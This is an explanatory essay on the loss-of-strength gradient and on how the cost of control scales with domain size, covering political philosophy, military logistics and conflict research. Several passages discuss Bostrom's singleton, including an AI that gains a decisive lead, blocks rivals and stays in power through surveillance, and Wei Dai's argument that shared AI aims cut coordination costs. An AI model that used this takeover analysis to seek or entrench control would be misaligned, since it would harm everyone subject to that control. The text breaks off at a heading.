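# The loss-of-strength gradient and whether the cost of control rises with the size of a domain

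## What it means for control to cost more as a domain grows

The loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which usable military strength falls with distance from its base. The economist Kenneth Boulding introduced the idea in 1962. Related claims hold that large territories, populations and organizations are hard to rule because messages travel slowly, officials serve themselves, and people in different places want different things from their government. All of these claims concern the cost of controlling a *domain*, meaning the territory, people and assets that one ruler, organization or system tries to control. *Control cost* means the resources the ruler spends on getting orders obeyed and on detecting and defeating resistance.

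A larger domain costs more to control in total, but it also yields more taxes, soldiers and goods to support that control. Whether cost limits a domain's size therefore depends on how the share of the yield spent on control changes as the domain grows. If that share rises fast enough to reach the whole yield before the domain covers the world, no single power could rule everything. If it stays flat or rises slowly, cost alone doesn't prevent a single power from doing so.

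### Montesquieu and Rousseau on large states

Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that a large empire "supposes a despotic authority in the person who governs." He reasoned that orders take a long time to reach distant places, so the prince has to make up the time by deciding quickly. In his view, a governor far from the capital grows slack unless he is afraid. Accidents multiply with the size of the state, so the law has to keep changing, and Montesquieu thought it should therefore come from a single person. If a king ruled a very large country more gently, his nobles would stop obeying him, because they would have nothing to fear from a government so slow and distant.

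Montesquieu thought republics faced a worse problem, because small ones fall to foreign powers and large ones to their own internal flaws. His solution was a confederation, in which small states keep their own governments and pool their defence. Large empires are still possible, and Montesquieu believed that Asia had always had them. The cost of size in such an empire is that the ruler governs by fear and the subjects lose their liberty.

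Jean-Jacques Rousseau was more pessimistic. In *The Social Contract* (1762, book II, chapter 9), he compared distant administration to a weight that grows heavier at the end of a longer lever. He argued that the people pay for the administration of their city, district and province, then for a viceroy and finally for the supreme government. Each tier costs more than the one below it, which leaves little for emergencies. He also wrote that subjects feel no affection for rulers they never see, and that one set of laws can't suit provinces with different customs and climates. Distant officials try to dodge central authority or exploit it, and controlling them absorbs all the energy of the public. He concluded that a state too big for its constitution ends up crushed under its own weight.

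In book III of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau added that growth requires more force at two levels. A larger population needs a proportionately stronger government to control it. But a stronger government has more chances to abuse its power, so the sovereign (for Rousseau, the citizens acting as a body) also needs more force to control the government.

Neither Montesquieu nor Rousseau measured the cost of control. Rousseau admitted that moral quantities can't be measured with geometrical accuracy, and the lever is only an analogy. The two left a good list of mechanisms but disagreed about the outcome. Montesquieu expected large empires to survive under despots, while Rousseau expected a state that outgrew its constitution to fall.

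### Four things that "size" mixes together

Distance, tiers of officials, differences between provinces and the number of strangers often grow together, but they don't have to. Rousseau's chapter moves from one to the next as if they were the same thing.

Distance is the most obvious reason a larger domain might cost more to control. Troops, officials and messages take longer to reach a far province and cost more to send. Population can raise costs separately, because more people means more taxpayers to assess, more disputes to settle and more possible rebels, even if everyone lives near the capital. Singapore has about six million people on an island some 50 kilometres across, while Greenland is more than 2,000 kilometres long and has fewer than 60,000 people. Costs that come from distance would be large for Greenland's government and very small for Singapore's.

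Layers of administration appear because one supervisor can direct only so many subordinates, a number that organization theorists call the *span of control*. With ten subordinates to each supervisor, seven layers are enough for 10 million people and ten layers are enough for 8 billion. Because the number of layers grows much more slowly than the population, any serious harm from adding them must come from what happens to orders and reports as they pass from one layer to the next.

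*Preference heterogeneity* is the degree to which the people governed want different things from their government. The other three don't determine it. A state can double its population by absorbing a neighbour that shares its language and religion or one that detests it, and the map may look much the same either way. Faster messengers reduce the time it takes to reach a hostile province, but they don't make it less hostile.

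### A test: the share of resources that control takes

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to sort serious costs from merely annoying ones. Suppose that a domain's resources grow in proportion to its population *N*, and that its control cost grows as *N* to the power *b*. Then the share of resources that goes on control grows as *N* to the power (*b* − 1):

share = starting share × (*N* ÷ starting population)^(*b* − 1)

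If *b* is exactly 1, the share stays the same as the domain grows. If *b* is below 1, a larger domain costs less per head to control, and if *b* is above 1, it costs more.

Suppose a state of 10 million people that spends 5% of its resources on control grows 800-fold, to 8 billion people, roughly the population of the world. With *b* = 1.1, the share spent on control would grow by a factor of 800^0.1, or about 1.95, to just under 10%. With *b* = 1.5, it would grow by a factor of 800^0.5, or about 28, so control would take all of the state's resources at 4 billion people and require 141% of them at 8 billion.

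| Exponent *b* | Share grows by a factor of | Share at 8 billion people | Population at which control takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 2.6% | never |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5% | never |
| 1.1 | 1.95 | 9.8% | about 10^20 |
| 1.28 | 6.5 | 32% | about 440 billion |
| 1.5 | 28 | 141% | 4 billion |

A rising cost of control therefore need not limit a domain's size. At *b* = 1.1, the cost per person rises with every person added, but the population ceiling is still billions of times the population of the Earth. If control starts at 5% of resources, *b* has to exceed about 1.45 before controlling a world-sized population uses up all of them.

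A ruler who wants the largest surplus after the cost of control would stop sooner. If control takes a share *s* of resources, each added person brings in one person's resources and adds *b* × *s* times that amount to the cost of control, so the surplus stops growing once *s* reaches 1/*b*. At *b* = 1.5 this happens when control takes two thirds of resources, at about 1.8 billion people, and further growth shrinks the surplus. Rousseau had something like this in mind when he wrote that every state has a maximum strength, which it loses by growing further.

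Geometry gives a rough idea of how a high exponent might arise. If people are spread evenly over flat land, four times the population fills four times the area, and the average person is twice as far from the capital. If the cost of controlling each person rises in proportion to distance, total cost grows as *N* to the power 1.5, which is the row of the table that fails. If the population grows by crowding into the same land, distance adds nothing. Cost grows even faster if it depends on pairwise dealings, because the number of pairs in a group grows almost as the square of its size. A central office avoids this growth. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note that *n* units that all deal with one another directly need *n*(*n* − 1) links, while *n* units that deal only with a headquarters need *n*.

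In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) counted the people whose main job is to coordinate others or manage their conflicts, and fitted a power law relating that count to the size of the organization or city. The exponent for managers was below 1 in all three datasets, at 0.94 across US federal agencies, 0.91 across Norwegian companies and 0.72 across South Korean ones. For lawyers in US cities it was 1.28.

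Their explanation is that structure matters more than size. Suppose anyone in a group may clash with anyone else, one pair in five does clash, and each manager can settle ten clashes but uses up half of what an average member produces. At about 200 members, the managers would use up the group's entire output. Splitting the group into departments removes most of the possible clashes, so the number of managers only has to grow in proportion to the number of members. Companies have departments, whereas a city is closer to the undivided group. Yang and colleagues add that anything whose exponent stays above 1 has a maximum size, beyond which every member would be a regulator, and has to reorganize to grow further.

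This is decent evidence against the idea that coordination always costs more as size increases. It is weaker evidence about ruling, because a headcount leaves out managers' pay, employees can quit and seldom take up arms, and even the largest companies are thousands of times smaller than humanity. Diversity may also add to the cost, separately from size. Industries with a wider mix of occupations had more managers than their size predicted (a correlation of 0.59), and federal agencies showed a weaker form of the same pattern (0.20). But a mix of occupations is very different from a mix of peoples who want different laws.

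Two of the test's inputs can change its answer even if *b* stays the same. One is the assumption that resources grow only in proportion to population. If a larger market makes everyone richer, the domain can sustain a control cost that rises more steeply. The other is the starting share. If an invention cut control cost to a tenth at every size and left *b* at 1.5, the share at 8 billion people would drop from 141% to 14%, putting control of the whole world within the domain's resources. The ceiling would rise from 4 billion people to 400 billion.

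### Agents who want something else

A good part of any control cost goes on the ruler's own agents. A ruler who can't be everywhere has to send someone, who has their own aims and knows things the ruler doesn't. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, in which one person (the principal) delegates to another (the agent), whom they observe imperfectly, and has difficulty getting the agent to serve the principal's aims.

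*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring and incentives, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" from decisions that still go against the principal's interest. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) separates the information gap into hidden information before the appointment and hidden action after it. An emperor choosing a governor can't easily tell the loyal candidate from the ambitious one. Once the governor has left for the province, the emperor can't see how much of the tax stays there.

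Jensen and Meckling saw the agency problem at every level of management, in governments as well as firms. The problem is tied to size because each new layer consists of agents whose job is to watch other agents. It also complicates the share test, because a ruler can spend less on monitoring and accept a large residual loss. A small control budget may therefore mean that control is weak rather than cheap.

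### Winning a world and keeping it

Holding a domain can take far more resources than conquering it, because control has to be maintained after the conquest is over. Montesquieu warned that if a conqueror tries to govern a vast new territory directly, his governors won't be able to contain the subjects and he won't be able to contain his governors. He will have to strip his own country of troops to compensate. Montesquieu advised restoring the local prince as a vassal instead. His example was Nader Shah, who defeated the Mughal emperor of India, seized his treasure and left him the country.

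The largest case is a whole world under one power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), that agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten. A singleton could enforce only a few background conditions and leave a great variety of independent groups to pursue their own goals, which would presumably cost much less than running everyone's affairs.

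Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. This could happen if a breakthrough in AI gave a single agency a decisive lead, which it then used to stop others from catching up. He is more guarded about whether a dominant AI could keep its power, which depends on the cost of control. Extra layers of bureaucracy would be a heavy burden for some singletons, but not all of them would necessarily be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. With good enough surveillance and other security technology, a singleton might even be stable forever.

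There are two opposing views of how size would affect such a power. On the first, the old difficulties of control apply to any ruler, human or machine. Strength fades with distance, as Boulding argued, and a ruler must either supervise or trust those who act far from the centre. Much of the knowledge needed for good decisions is local and short-lived, a point that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no single mind could ever collect it. The ruler of a whole world would also face every group that would prefer a different ruler. A power that tried to control all of it would therefore have to loosen its control or exhaust itself.

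On the second view, most of these costs come from human limits. Human officials have private aims and can absorb only so much information. Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI systems could all share one set of aims, which would remove most of the cost of coordinating them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much local know-how into data that can be sent to headquarters, and to give headquarters the capacity to use it. If this view is right, controlling a world might one day take no larger a share of its resources than controlling a country takes now.

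## How military strength falls with distance

Kenneth Boulding set out the loss-of-strength gradient in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), which applied economic models to war. He summed it up as "the further, the weaker" and drew a diagram that shows how far a state's power reaches and when a weaker state can survive a stronger one.

### Boulding's diagram

A graph can represent the world as a straight line, with country A at the left end and country B at the right. A mark above each country shows its home strength, the most force it can use on its own territory, and a line slopes down from each mark towards the other country. The height of A's sloping line at any place is the strength A could still use there, and its steepness is A's loss-of-strength gradient. The countries are equally strong where the two sloping lines cross. Each country predominates on its own side of that point, in what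 Boulding called its sphere of influence.

Suppose A has a home strength of 100 and loses 10 for every 1,000 km. B has a home strength of 60 and loses 20 for every 1,000 km, and the two are 5,000 km apart. At *x* thousand kilometres from A, their strengths are:

A: 100 − 10*x*

B: 60 − 20(5 − *x*)

These are equal when *x* is 140 ÷ 30, or about 4.67, which is about 4,670 km from A and 330 km from B. Each side can field about 53 there. If A advances to B's home, it arrives with 50 and meets 60. Boulding called a country in B's position *unconditionally viable*, meaning that no rival can bring superior strength to its home, so its survival doesn't depend on anyone's restraint.

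If A's loss rate halves to 5 per 1,000 km, A still has a strength of 75 at B's home and is stronger than B everywhere on the line. B hasn't lost any strength, but it now survives only if A lets it or a third country deters A.

B is safe at home if the gap between the two home strengths (here 40) is smaller than the strength A loses on the way (50 at first, then 25). B's own loss rate affects how much territory it can dominate, but not whether A can overrun B, because B's home forces don't have to travel.

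A can also shorten the journey by keeping a *forward base* near a possible battlefield, so that its forces do not have to travel from home. On the diagram, A's line has a new peak at the base and falls again from there.

| Case | A's strength at B's home | B's strength at home | Point of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 60 | 4,670 km from A |
| A loses 5 per 1,000 km instead of 10 | 75 | 60 | none |
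| A raises its home strength to 115 | 65 | 60 | none |
| A keeps a force of 80 at a base 1,000 km from B | 70 | 60 | none |
| B raises its home strength to 80 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 km from A |

Boulding, who had the Cold War in mind, thought it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total stock of weapons, especially nuclear ones (Demarest, Welch and Bartles 2016, *Risk Distance*). Japan served as a forward base in the Korean War. American troops started moving from there to Korea the day after President Truman committed ground forces (Pickering 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). A state with a forward base still has to carry the garrison's supplies over the same long distance, in peacetime as well as in war, and the troops stationed there are unavailable elsewhere.

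The diagram also gives a rough test for a power that wants to dominate the whole Earth, where no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. At a loss of 10 per 1,000 km, A's strength runs out 10,000 km from home. At 5 per 1,000 km, it runs out only on the far side of the planet, but A still couldn't beat a defender with a strength of 60 more than 8,000 km away. To beat that defender anywhere, A would have to cut its loss rate below 2 per 1,000 km, or keep the loss rate at 10 and raise its home strength above 260.

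Even that would only let A win one war at a time. Each line in the diagram shows a country's strength when it sends everything it has to a single place, but a ruler may have to hold many places at once. Suppose A, with the lower loss rate, faces two countries like B in opposite directions. Each expedition loses 25 on the way and has to arrive with more than 60, so A needs more than 170 at home to beat both at once. Boulding's model describes a war between two states, and ruling a large domain probably takes more strength than it implies.

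In *War Without Pain, and Other Models* (Schelling, 1963), a review of Boulding's book, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling also pointed out that the model contains no uncertainty. An army that goes too far and loses momentum in enemy territory seldom settles at a point of equal strength. More often the enemy drives it back. Schelling doubted that any two-country model could explain how the Americans won their independence. He also thought that Boulding should have spelled out what each side stood to gain or lose. A weak defender can survive by inflicting more losses than the attacker will accept. Schelling's example was a battle in 1444 in which a Swiss force, outnumbered fifteen to one, killed twice its own number before the French Dauphin's army wiped it out, and the Dauphin then took his army home.

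### What uses up strength on the way

Schelling noted that if distance is measured in transport cost instead of miles, a steeper or shallower gradient becomes a longer or shorter distance. The slope therefore summarizes everything that makes it expensive to move and supply an army.

The simplest of these losses is the food that carriers eat. Suppose a porter can carry 30 days' food and eats one day's worth each day. On a trip of ten days out and ten days back, the porter eats 20 days' food and delivers 10. If the army is 15 days away, the porter delivers nothing. An army that also leaves 1,000 soldiers to guard every 100 km of road has 10,000 fewer at the front after 1,000 km, and the guards need food too. The soldiers who reach the front are tired, and some are sick.

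Demarest and colleagues give a modern example from the war in Afghanistan, though they present it as office talk and partly as rumour. A meal for an American soldier in the Arghandab district might have cost taxpayers about $130, because trucks had to bring it from the port of Karachi, while a Taliban fighter's lunch may have cost only $10. Perhaps $20 of the $130 went to the Taliban in payments along the road, in which case American taxpayers were also funding the Taliban.

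Terrain and borders can make strength fall faster with distance for one side than for the other. Someone fleeing up a mountain valley knows which stream to follow at each fork, while the pursuer often has to guess. Commanders may order a squad to stop at an international border because of the political risk, even though the border may be almost invisible on the ground. Demarest and colleagues mention the Taliban's sanctuaries in Pakistan as an example. Obstacles like these make usable strength drop suddenly at a particular place, which a straight line doesn't capture.

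Armies often stop well before their strength runs out. Demarest and colleagues define *risk distance* as the distance beyond which it would be imprudent to go on. A commander also has to think about getting home, because an enemy can cut off a force that has gone too far. The risk distance is shorter when travel takes more resources. In very hot, dry weather, for example, a unit has to carry more water, so it can't safely go as far.

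Delay adds another risk. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks warns that the United States is short of transport and would need months to build up its forces in a threatened region, while its potential adversaries aim to finish their local wars as quickly as possible. Those adversaries could also attack American units on the way. A force that would have been strong enough might therefore arrive too late or badly damaged.

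Scholars disagree about how much distance still weakens military strength in modern war. Boulding revised his view in 1965, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published figures showing that long-distance transport costs little.

### Putting a number on strength

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita turned the idea into a formula in *The War Trap* (1981). He started from a state's capability, its share of the world's total military, industrial and demographic resources, and reduced it according to the number of days its forces would need to travel:

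adjusted capability = capability ^ log₁₀(miles ÷ miles per day + 10 − *e*)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The exponent equals 1 at about 2.7 days' travel and rises as travel time increases. Because capability is less than 1, raising it to a higher power gives a smaller number.

If a state with 20% of the world's capability sends forces 5,000 miles at 500 miles a day, the journey takes ten days. The exponent is then about 1.24, which reduces the state's capability to 13.6%, about two thirds of the original. A state with 2% would drop to about 0.8%, or two fifths of the original. If both moved at 250 miles a day, the larger state would keep half of its capability and the smaller one less than a fifth. Distance therefore reduces a weak state's capability by a larger proportion than a strong state's, and faster transport reduces the loss for both.

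These results follow from the shape of the curve, which was assumed rather than derived from measurements of armies' strength on arrival. The curve also depends on where distance is measured from. Bueno de Mesquita meant the distance from a nation's seat of power to the place where it has to use that power, but troops may set out from a border or an overseas base.

Boulding thought in 1962 that measuring strength would be difficult but possible, but by 1989, Pickering reports, he had decided that constructing a variable for power was "virtually impossible." If he was right, no one can measure the gradient directly either, since it is strength lost per kilometre. Researchers have mostly studied things they can count, such as how far states send their forces and how often distant states fight.

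### How far states send forces and whom they fight

*Power projection* means applying military force far from home. Markowitz and Fariss (2013), in *Going the Distance*, asked what determines how far states project power. They analysed the international system as a whole from 1870 to 1936 and all militarized international disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars, from 1870 to 2000. States projected power more often and farther away when doing so became cheaper or when they became wealthier.

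This supports Boulding's idea that cost limits reach. But it concerns where forces went, and governments usually avoid sending troops where they expect to be too weak. It doesn't measure how much strength a force lost on the way.

Pickering studied the distance between states that fight. Earlier researchers had often used the distance between capitals, which can be misleading. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, but the United States and Mexico share a long border and went to war in 1846. Pickering drew new maps for every year from 1946 to 2010 and calculated ten measures of distance, including the distances between two states' nearest points, farthest points and capitals, and from one state's capital to the other's border.

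One set of Pickering's tests covered 553,274 pair-years from 1946 to 2001, where a pair-year is one pair of states in one year. Only 294 of them involved war. Each additional 1,000 km between two states' nearest points was associated with about 27% lower odds of war, compared with 18% for the distance between capitals and 14% for the distance between farthest points. Every measure Pickering tested had a statistically significant relationship with conflict.

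The size of the effect depended heavily on how distance was measured. Pickering also compared close pairs of states (at the 5th percentile of distance) with distant pairs (at the 95th), this time counting all militarized disputes. The close pairs were 4.7 times as likely to have a dispute when distance was measured between nearest points, 24 times as likely when it was measured between capitals, and 33 times as likely when average distance was used. There is good evidence that distant states fight less, but these ratios are a poor guide to how steeply strength declines.

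Distance also complicates a long dispute over which balance of power is most dangerous. *Deficiency of Disparity* describes power transition theory, which predicts war when a rising, dissatisfied state approaches equality with the dominant one. Other scholars think a large imbalance is more likely to lead to conflict. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that researchers who ignore the loss-of-strength gradient mismeasure states' relative power. In the example above, A and B have home strengths of 100 and 60, but they are nearly equal at B's home, at 50 to 60, and A leads by 75 to 10 halfway between them. A researcher who compared only home strengths would put the balance at 100 to 60 in both places.

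### Lost strength or lost interest

Distant states might also fight less because they have less to fight about. Pickering groups the explanations in the literature under three analogies: boxers can't fight unless they can reach each other, next-door neighbours quarrel more than people who live several houses apart, and a boil on your own neck worries you more than a famine in China. The first is about strength and the other two are about motive, but all three predict fewer wars at long distances.

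A state with a strong enough motive can also fight effectively far from home. Britain fought Argentina for the Falkland Islands in 1982, almost 13,000 km from London, using Ascension Island, about halfway, as a staging base.

Wealth and size affect both explanations, so they can't be used to separate them. Hegre (2008) argues in *Gravitating toward War* that larger and more powerful countries have a greater ability to fight and stronger incentives to do so. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) argue in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* that what states want depends on how they make their money. States that rely less on income from land should care less about controlling territory and more about access to distant markets. An industrializing country might therefore send its navy farther because ships have become cheaper, because it has more trade to protect, or both.

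Counts of wars are also hard to interpret under Boulding's own model, in which a weak state that faces overwhelming strength should give in without fighting. Two distant states may never fight because neither can reach the other, because neither cares to, or because one dominates so completely that the other doesn't resist. The counts can't distinguish between these cases, so they are decent evidence that distance affects conflict but only weak evidence of how much it reduces strength.

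A better test would change the distance to a place while leaving its people and terrain the same. That occasionally happens inside states, when a government moves its capital or a border shifts.

### Distance weakens challengers too

Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, applied Boulding's model to civil wars. Under the model, armies should fight where their strengths are comparable. A stronger government pushes that point outwards, so civil wars should start farther from the capital in stronger states. Buhaug tested this using data on the exact locations where civil wars began.

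The length of civil wars is more direct evidence of fighting strength. Buhaug, Gates and Lujala (2009), in *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, found that wars far from the government's main stronghold lasted substantially longer, as did wars along remote international borders. This is consistent with government forces weakening with distance, but a government may also try less hard to recover a remote province than to save its capital.

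Rebels also lose strength with distance. To overthrow the government, they have to bring their forces to the capital, so distance protects the ruler. Campante, Do and Guimaraes (2015), in *Capital Cities, Conflict, and Misgovernance*, illustrate this with France. Around the time of the Revolution, Paris had about 550,000 of the country's 29 million people. Yet between 1789 and 1900 it had 19 independent episodes of fighting at barricades, compared with 9 in the rest of France.

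In their model, a group's net gain from rebelling is:

gain = *y* ÷ *w* − *T* × *l* − *c*

Here *y* is a constant and *w* is the income the ruler leaves to the group, so a group that gets less has more to gain from a revolt. *T* is the penalty for being far from the capital, and *l* is 1 for a distant group and 0 for one in the capital. The cost of organizing a revolt, *c*, varies unpredictably. The group rebels if the result is zero or more. Because of the distance penalty, a ruler can leave distant groups less income and still keep them quiet. Keeping groups near the capital equally quiet would take more income, so the ruler accepts a greater risk of revolt there, even though such revolts are more dangerous.

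Campante and colleagues tested this by dividing the world's land into squares half a degree on each side. In relatively undemocratic countries between 1989 and 2008, halving a square's distance to the capital was associated with a 2.2-percentage-point higher chance of civil conflict, compared with an average chance of 13.1%. They found no such link in more democratic countries, where rulers have less reason to fear armed revolt. They also found none for conflicts over territory, in which rebels typically want to break away and don't need to reach the capital.

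They then followed the same squares from 1946 to 2005, as governments moved their capitals and countries such as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. In undemocratic countries, conflict became more likely to start in a square when the capital moved closer to it. This was also true within five years of the change, which is probably too soon for slow shifts in population to explain it. When the capital moved farther away, conflicts there over who should govern were less likely to be followed by regime change.

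This comes closer to isolating the effect of distance than comparing pairs of countries, since each square keeps its terrain and, at least at first, most of its people. Campante and colleagues still don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Rulers don't choose new capitals at random, and few countries changed capitals or borders. The data on ongoing conflict are also imprecise, because everything inside a circle around the recorded battles counts as a conflict area.

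Rulers have acted as if distance protects them. Since the First World War, some independent country has moved its capital about once every six years, usually to a much smaller city. Brazil's president Juscelino Kubitschek, who moved the capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960, worried that a tram strike in Rio could bring down a president. In 2005 Myanmar's government left Yangon, a city of about four million, for a new capital 330 km away, which it had planned without mobile phone coverage.

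This protection may leave the population worse governed. Campante and colleagues compared how far a country's population lives from its capital with World Bank ratings of how well the country is governed. Across 36 autocracies, a capital more isolated by one standard deviation went with governance about 0.3 standard deviations worse. That is about 40% of the gap in governance between Kenya, which was average for an autocracy on both measures, and Sudan. Across 31 established democracies, the two measures were essentially unrelated.

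Autocracies with isolated capitals also spent less on their militaries, and they were no less politically stable than other autocracies. Campante and colleagues suggest that distance substitutes for soldiers, so a ruler who is hard to reach needs fewer troops for protection. They expect isolation to make it easier to govern badly, and bad governments to have more reason to isolate themselves.

When rebels want to secede rather than overthrow the government, its army has to come to them. *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001* divides Africa into squares 100 km on each side and reports that territorial conflict was more likely in thinly populated regions near the state border and far from the capital. A larger domain can therefore make it harder to overthrow the ruler and easier for a distant province to break away.

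## Whether long-range weapons and cheap transport removed the cost of distance

In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1965), Boulding argued that technology had greatly reduced the loss of strength he had described three years earlier. He still called "the further the weaker" an iron law of all organization, but said it holds only beyond a certain point, which he thought had moved much farther out.

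Cheaper transport was part of the change. Moving soldiers and weapons costs money, as moving goods does, and Boulding blamed this cost for the collapse of earlier attempts at a world state. A ruler's threats weakened near the edge of an empire, so a rival could set up there. Good organization let Rome put this off for a long time, but he thought even its empire was too large for the techniques of its day.

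The other part was the range of projectiles. Arrows and spears reached a few yards, early guns a few hundred yards, and the guns of 1900 a few miles. By 1965 the range was approaching 12,500 miles (20,000 km), which is half the Earth's circumference and the farthest away any target can be. Boulding reasoned that a state is safe from an enemy's projectiles only if it dominates a belt around its heartland as wide as their range. Otherwise the enemy can shoot from the edge without occupying the country. Missiles that reach everywhere make such a belt impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union had probably been the last two unconditionally viable states, and Boulding concluded that they no longer were.

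Boulding also wrote that a world state had become possible, though not necessary. Missiles alone do little to bring one about, because they let the two superpowers destroy each other's cities but not govern each other's people. Cheaper transport of armies matters more for ruling a large domain, but he gave no figures for it.

### The long haul and the last stretch

Wohlstetter's *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968) gave figures to counter the diplomat George Kennan's claim that a nation's power weakens in proportion to distance, an idea that the Vietnam War had made popular again. It drew on detailed studies of military supply in Thailand, the Himalayas, Iran, Lebanon and Korea, which showed that each side could carry far more to these areas than it could move around inside them.

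The slowest stage of the journey sets the rate for all of it:

supplies reaching the front per day = the smallest of (long-haul capacity, port capacity, road and rail capacity)

For a war in the Himalayas, the United States might have delivered 200,000 tons a day to Calcutta, but only a tiny fraction could have reached troops in the mountains. Suppose the mountain roads could carry 500 tons a day. Doubling the length of the sea voyage might cut deliveries to Calcutta to 100,000 tons a day, but the front would still get 500.

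Harbours, railways, terrain and climate matter more than the length of the voyage, and they sometimes favour the more distant side. On the border between Thailand and Laos, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles (13,700 km) away as China could from 450 miles (720 km). In several parts of Iran, the United States could deliver about as much as the neighbouring Soviet Union. A rich country can also build new ports and roads near the fighting.

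Distance also added little cost. If the Korean War had been 2,000 miles (3,200 km) farther from the United States, the extra cost of supporting American forces there would have been less than 0.3% of the war's annual cost. If that cost rises in proportion to distance, even 10,000 extra miles would add less than 1.5%. Wohlstetter expected long hauls to get cheaper still. The C-5A transport plane would carry a ton of cargo a mile at a tenth of the DC-3's cost. A 150,000-ton oil tanker could move crude oil 5,000 miles for $1.69 a ton, compared with $7.29 for a 10,000-ton tanker.

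This is strong evidence that freight is a minor part of the cost of a distant war, at least for a superpower whose ships arrive safely, but much weaker evidence about a war in which the enemy attacks the ships, ports and airfields. The United States also had a huge fleet and bases in Japan before the Korean War began, so the 0.3% is the cost of extra distance for a country that had already paid for the means to cross an ocean.

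Wohlstetter showed that most of the difficulty in reaching the front comes near the end of the journey, which is consistent with strength falling along the way. The $130 meal that Demarest and colleagues described, which was trucked inland to Afghanistan, fits this pattern.

Wohlstetter warned that his figures should "fortify no illusion of omnipotence." Other countries would get the same transport, and he thought that better weapons were largely irrelevant to revolutionary wars, near or far. He added that the ability to fight "cannot be directly translated into political authority." France was an American ally, but Charles de Gaulle largely acted as he chose. Cuba defied the United States despite being tiny and close to Florida, which suggests that distance is not the main obstacle to control.

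### Webb's reply and the Falklands

Kieran Webb defended the loss-of-strength gradient in 2007, when the United States was closing many of its overseas bases. President George W. Bush had suggested that being close to a battlefield had come to matter less. Webb thought this was a mistake, for two reasons. War is competitive, so rivals acquire the same transport and weapons, and an advantage that makes distant wars easy doesn't last. Great powers also decline, and a country that gives up its forward bases while it is strong may be unable to fight far from home once it is weaker.

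Webb also pointed out that aircraft had replaced ships much less than people thought. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, ships delivered about 85% of the dry cargo sent to the war zone. Two thirds of all sea cargo was fuel, and three quarters of that fuel moved only within the region, so about half of the sea cargo never crossed an ocean. This was possible partly because the Americans were fighting near some of the world's largest oil producers, whose governments supported them.

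Britain had no such help nearby in the Falklands War of 1982, another of Webb's cases. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) credits Britain's victory chiefly to its ability to sustain a naval task force so far from home, in a campaign it hadn't planned for. NIDS reports that when British Vulcan bombers flew from Ascension Island to attack the airfield at Port Stanley, 11 tanker aircraft passed fuel along in relays on the way out, and two more joined for the return. It also reports that British forces used ammunition at several times the rate they had expected.

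Wohlstetter's supporters and Webb's can both cite the Falklands War. Britain defeated a country that was fighting about 500 km from its own coast, so distance didn't decide the outcome. But the bombing needed 13 refuelling tankers, and Britain was lucky to own an island halfway. To hold the Falklands afterwards, it sent a garrison larger than the civilian population of under 2,000.

### Destroying a target and holding a place

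Long-range weapons make destruction much easier, but they do little to help occupy or police a place. A missile can destroy a target within minutes of launch, with none of the attacker's people nearby. Occupying a place takes soldiers who stay there and keep rivals out, and policing it takes people who can identify and stop rule-breakers every day.

Military planners often assume that a contested occupation needs about one soldier for every 50 inhabitants. Iran has about 90 million people, so by this rule an occupier would need 1.8 million soldiers, more than the United States has on active duty. Cheaper transport would reduce the cost of getting them there but not the number needed, which depends on population rather than distance.

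Troops might also have to fight their way in. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy Geography* (2024) cites the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender, and argues that distance makes it harder to gather that many at the decisive place and time. Demarest and colleagues mapped where the United States could prudently send an armoured brigade uninvited, and in 2016 judged that most of the Earth's land was out of bounds. Some obstacles were physical, such as the remoteness of central Africa, and others were moral or political, as with an invasion of Canada.

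Iraq shows that defeating a country can be much easier than controlling it. According to Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026), the United States gathered more than half a million troops in the region within a few months for the 1991 war, then won the ground campaign in 100 hours. In 2003 American forces overthrew the Iraqi government just as easily, but an insurgency and a civil war followed, with repeated attacks on American bases in the country.

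Even destruction costs more at longer range. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimates in *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* that a Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2.6 million and an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit about $100,000. Both deliver 1,000 pounds with great precision, but an aircraft has to carry the bomb close to the target, which is dangerous while the enemy's air defences still work.

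The difference adds up quickly in a large war. The United States attacked more than 13,000 targets in Iran during six weeks of fighting in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. Using one weapon per target would cost about $34 billion with Tomahawks or $1.3 billion with guided bombs. Ships also run out of missiles. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* calculated that firing 319 Tomahawks would nearly empty the American ships in the region, and ships can't reload them at sea.

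Long-range weapons may still be enough for a ruler who only wants to forbid a few visible things, as Bostrom's singleton might. If it banned certain factories, it could enforce the ban by bombing them, without occupying the country.

### The June 2025 raid on Iran

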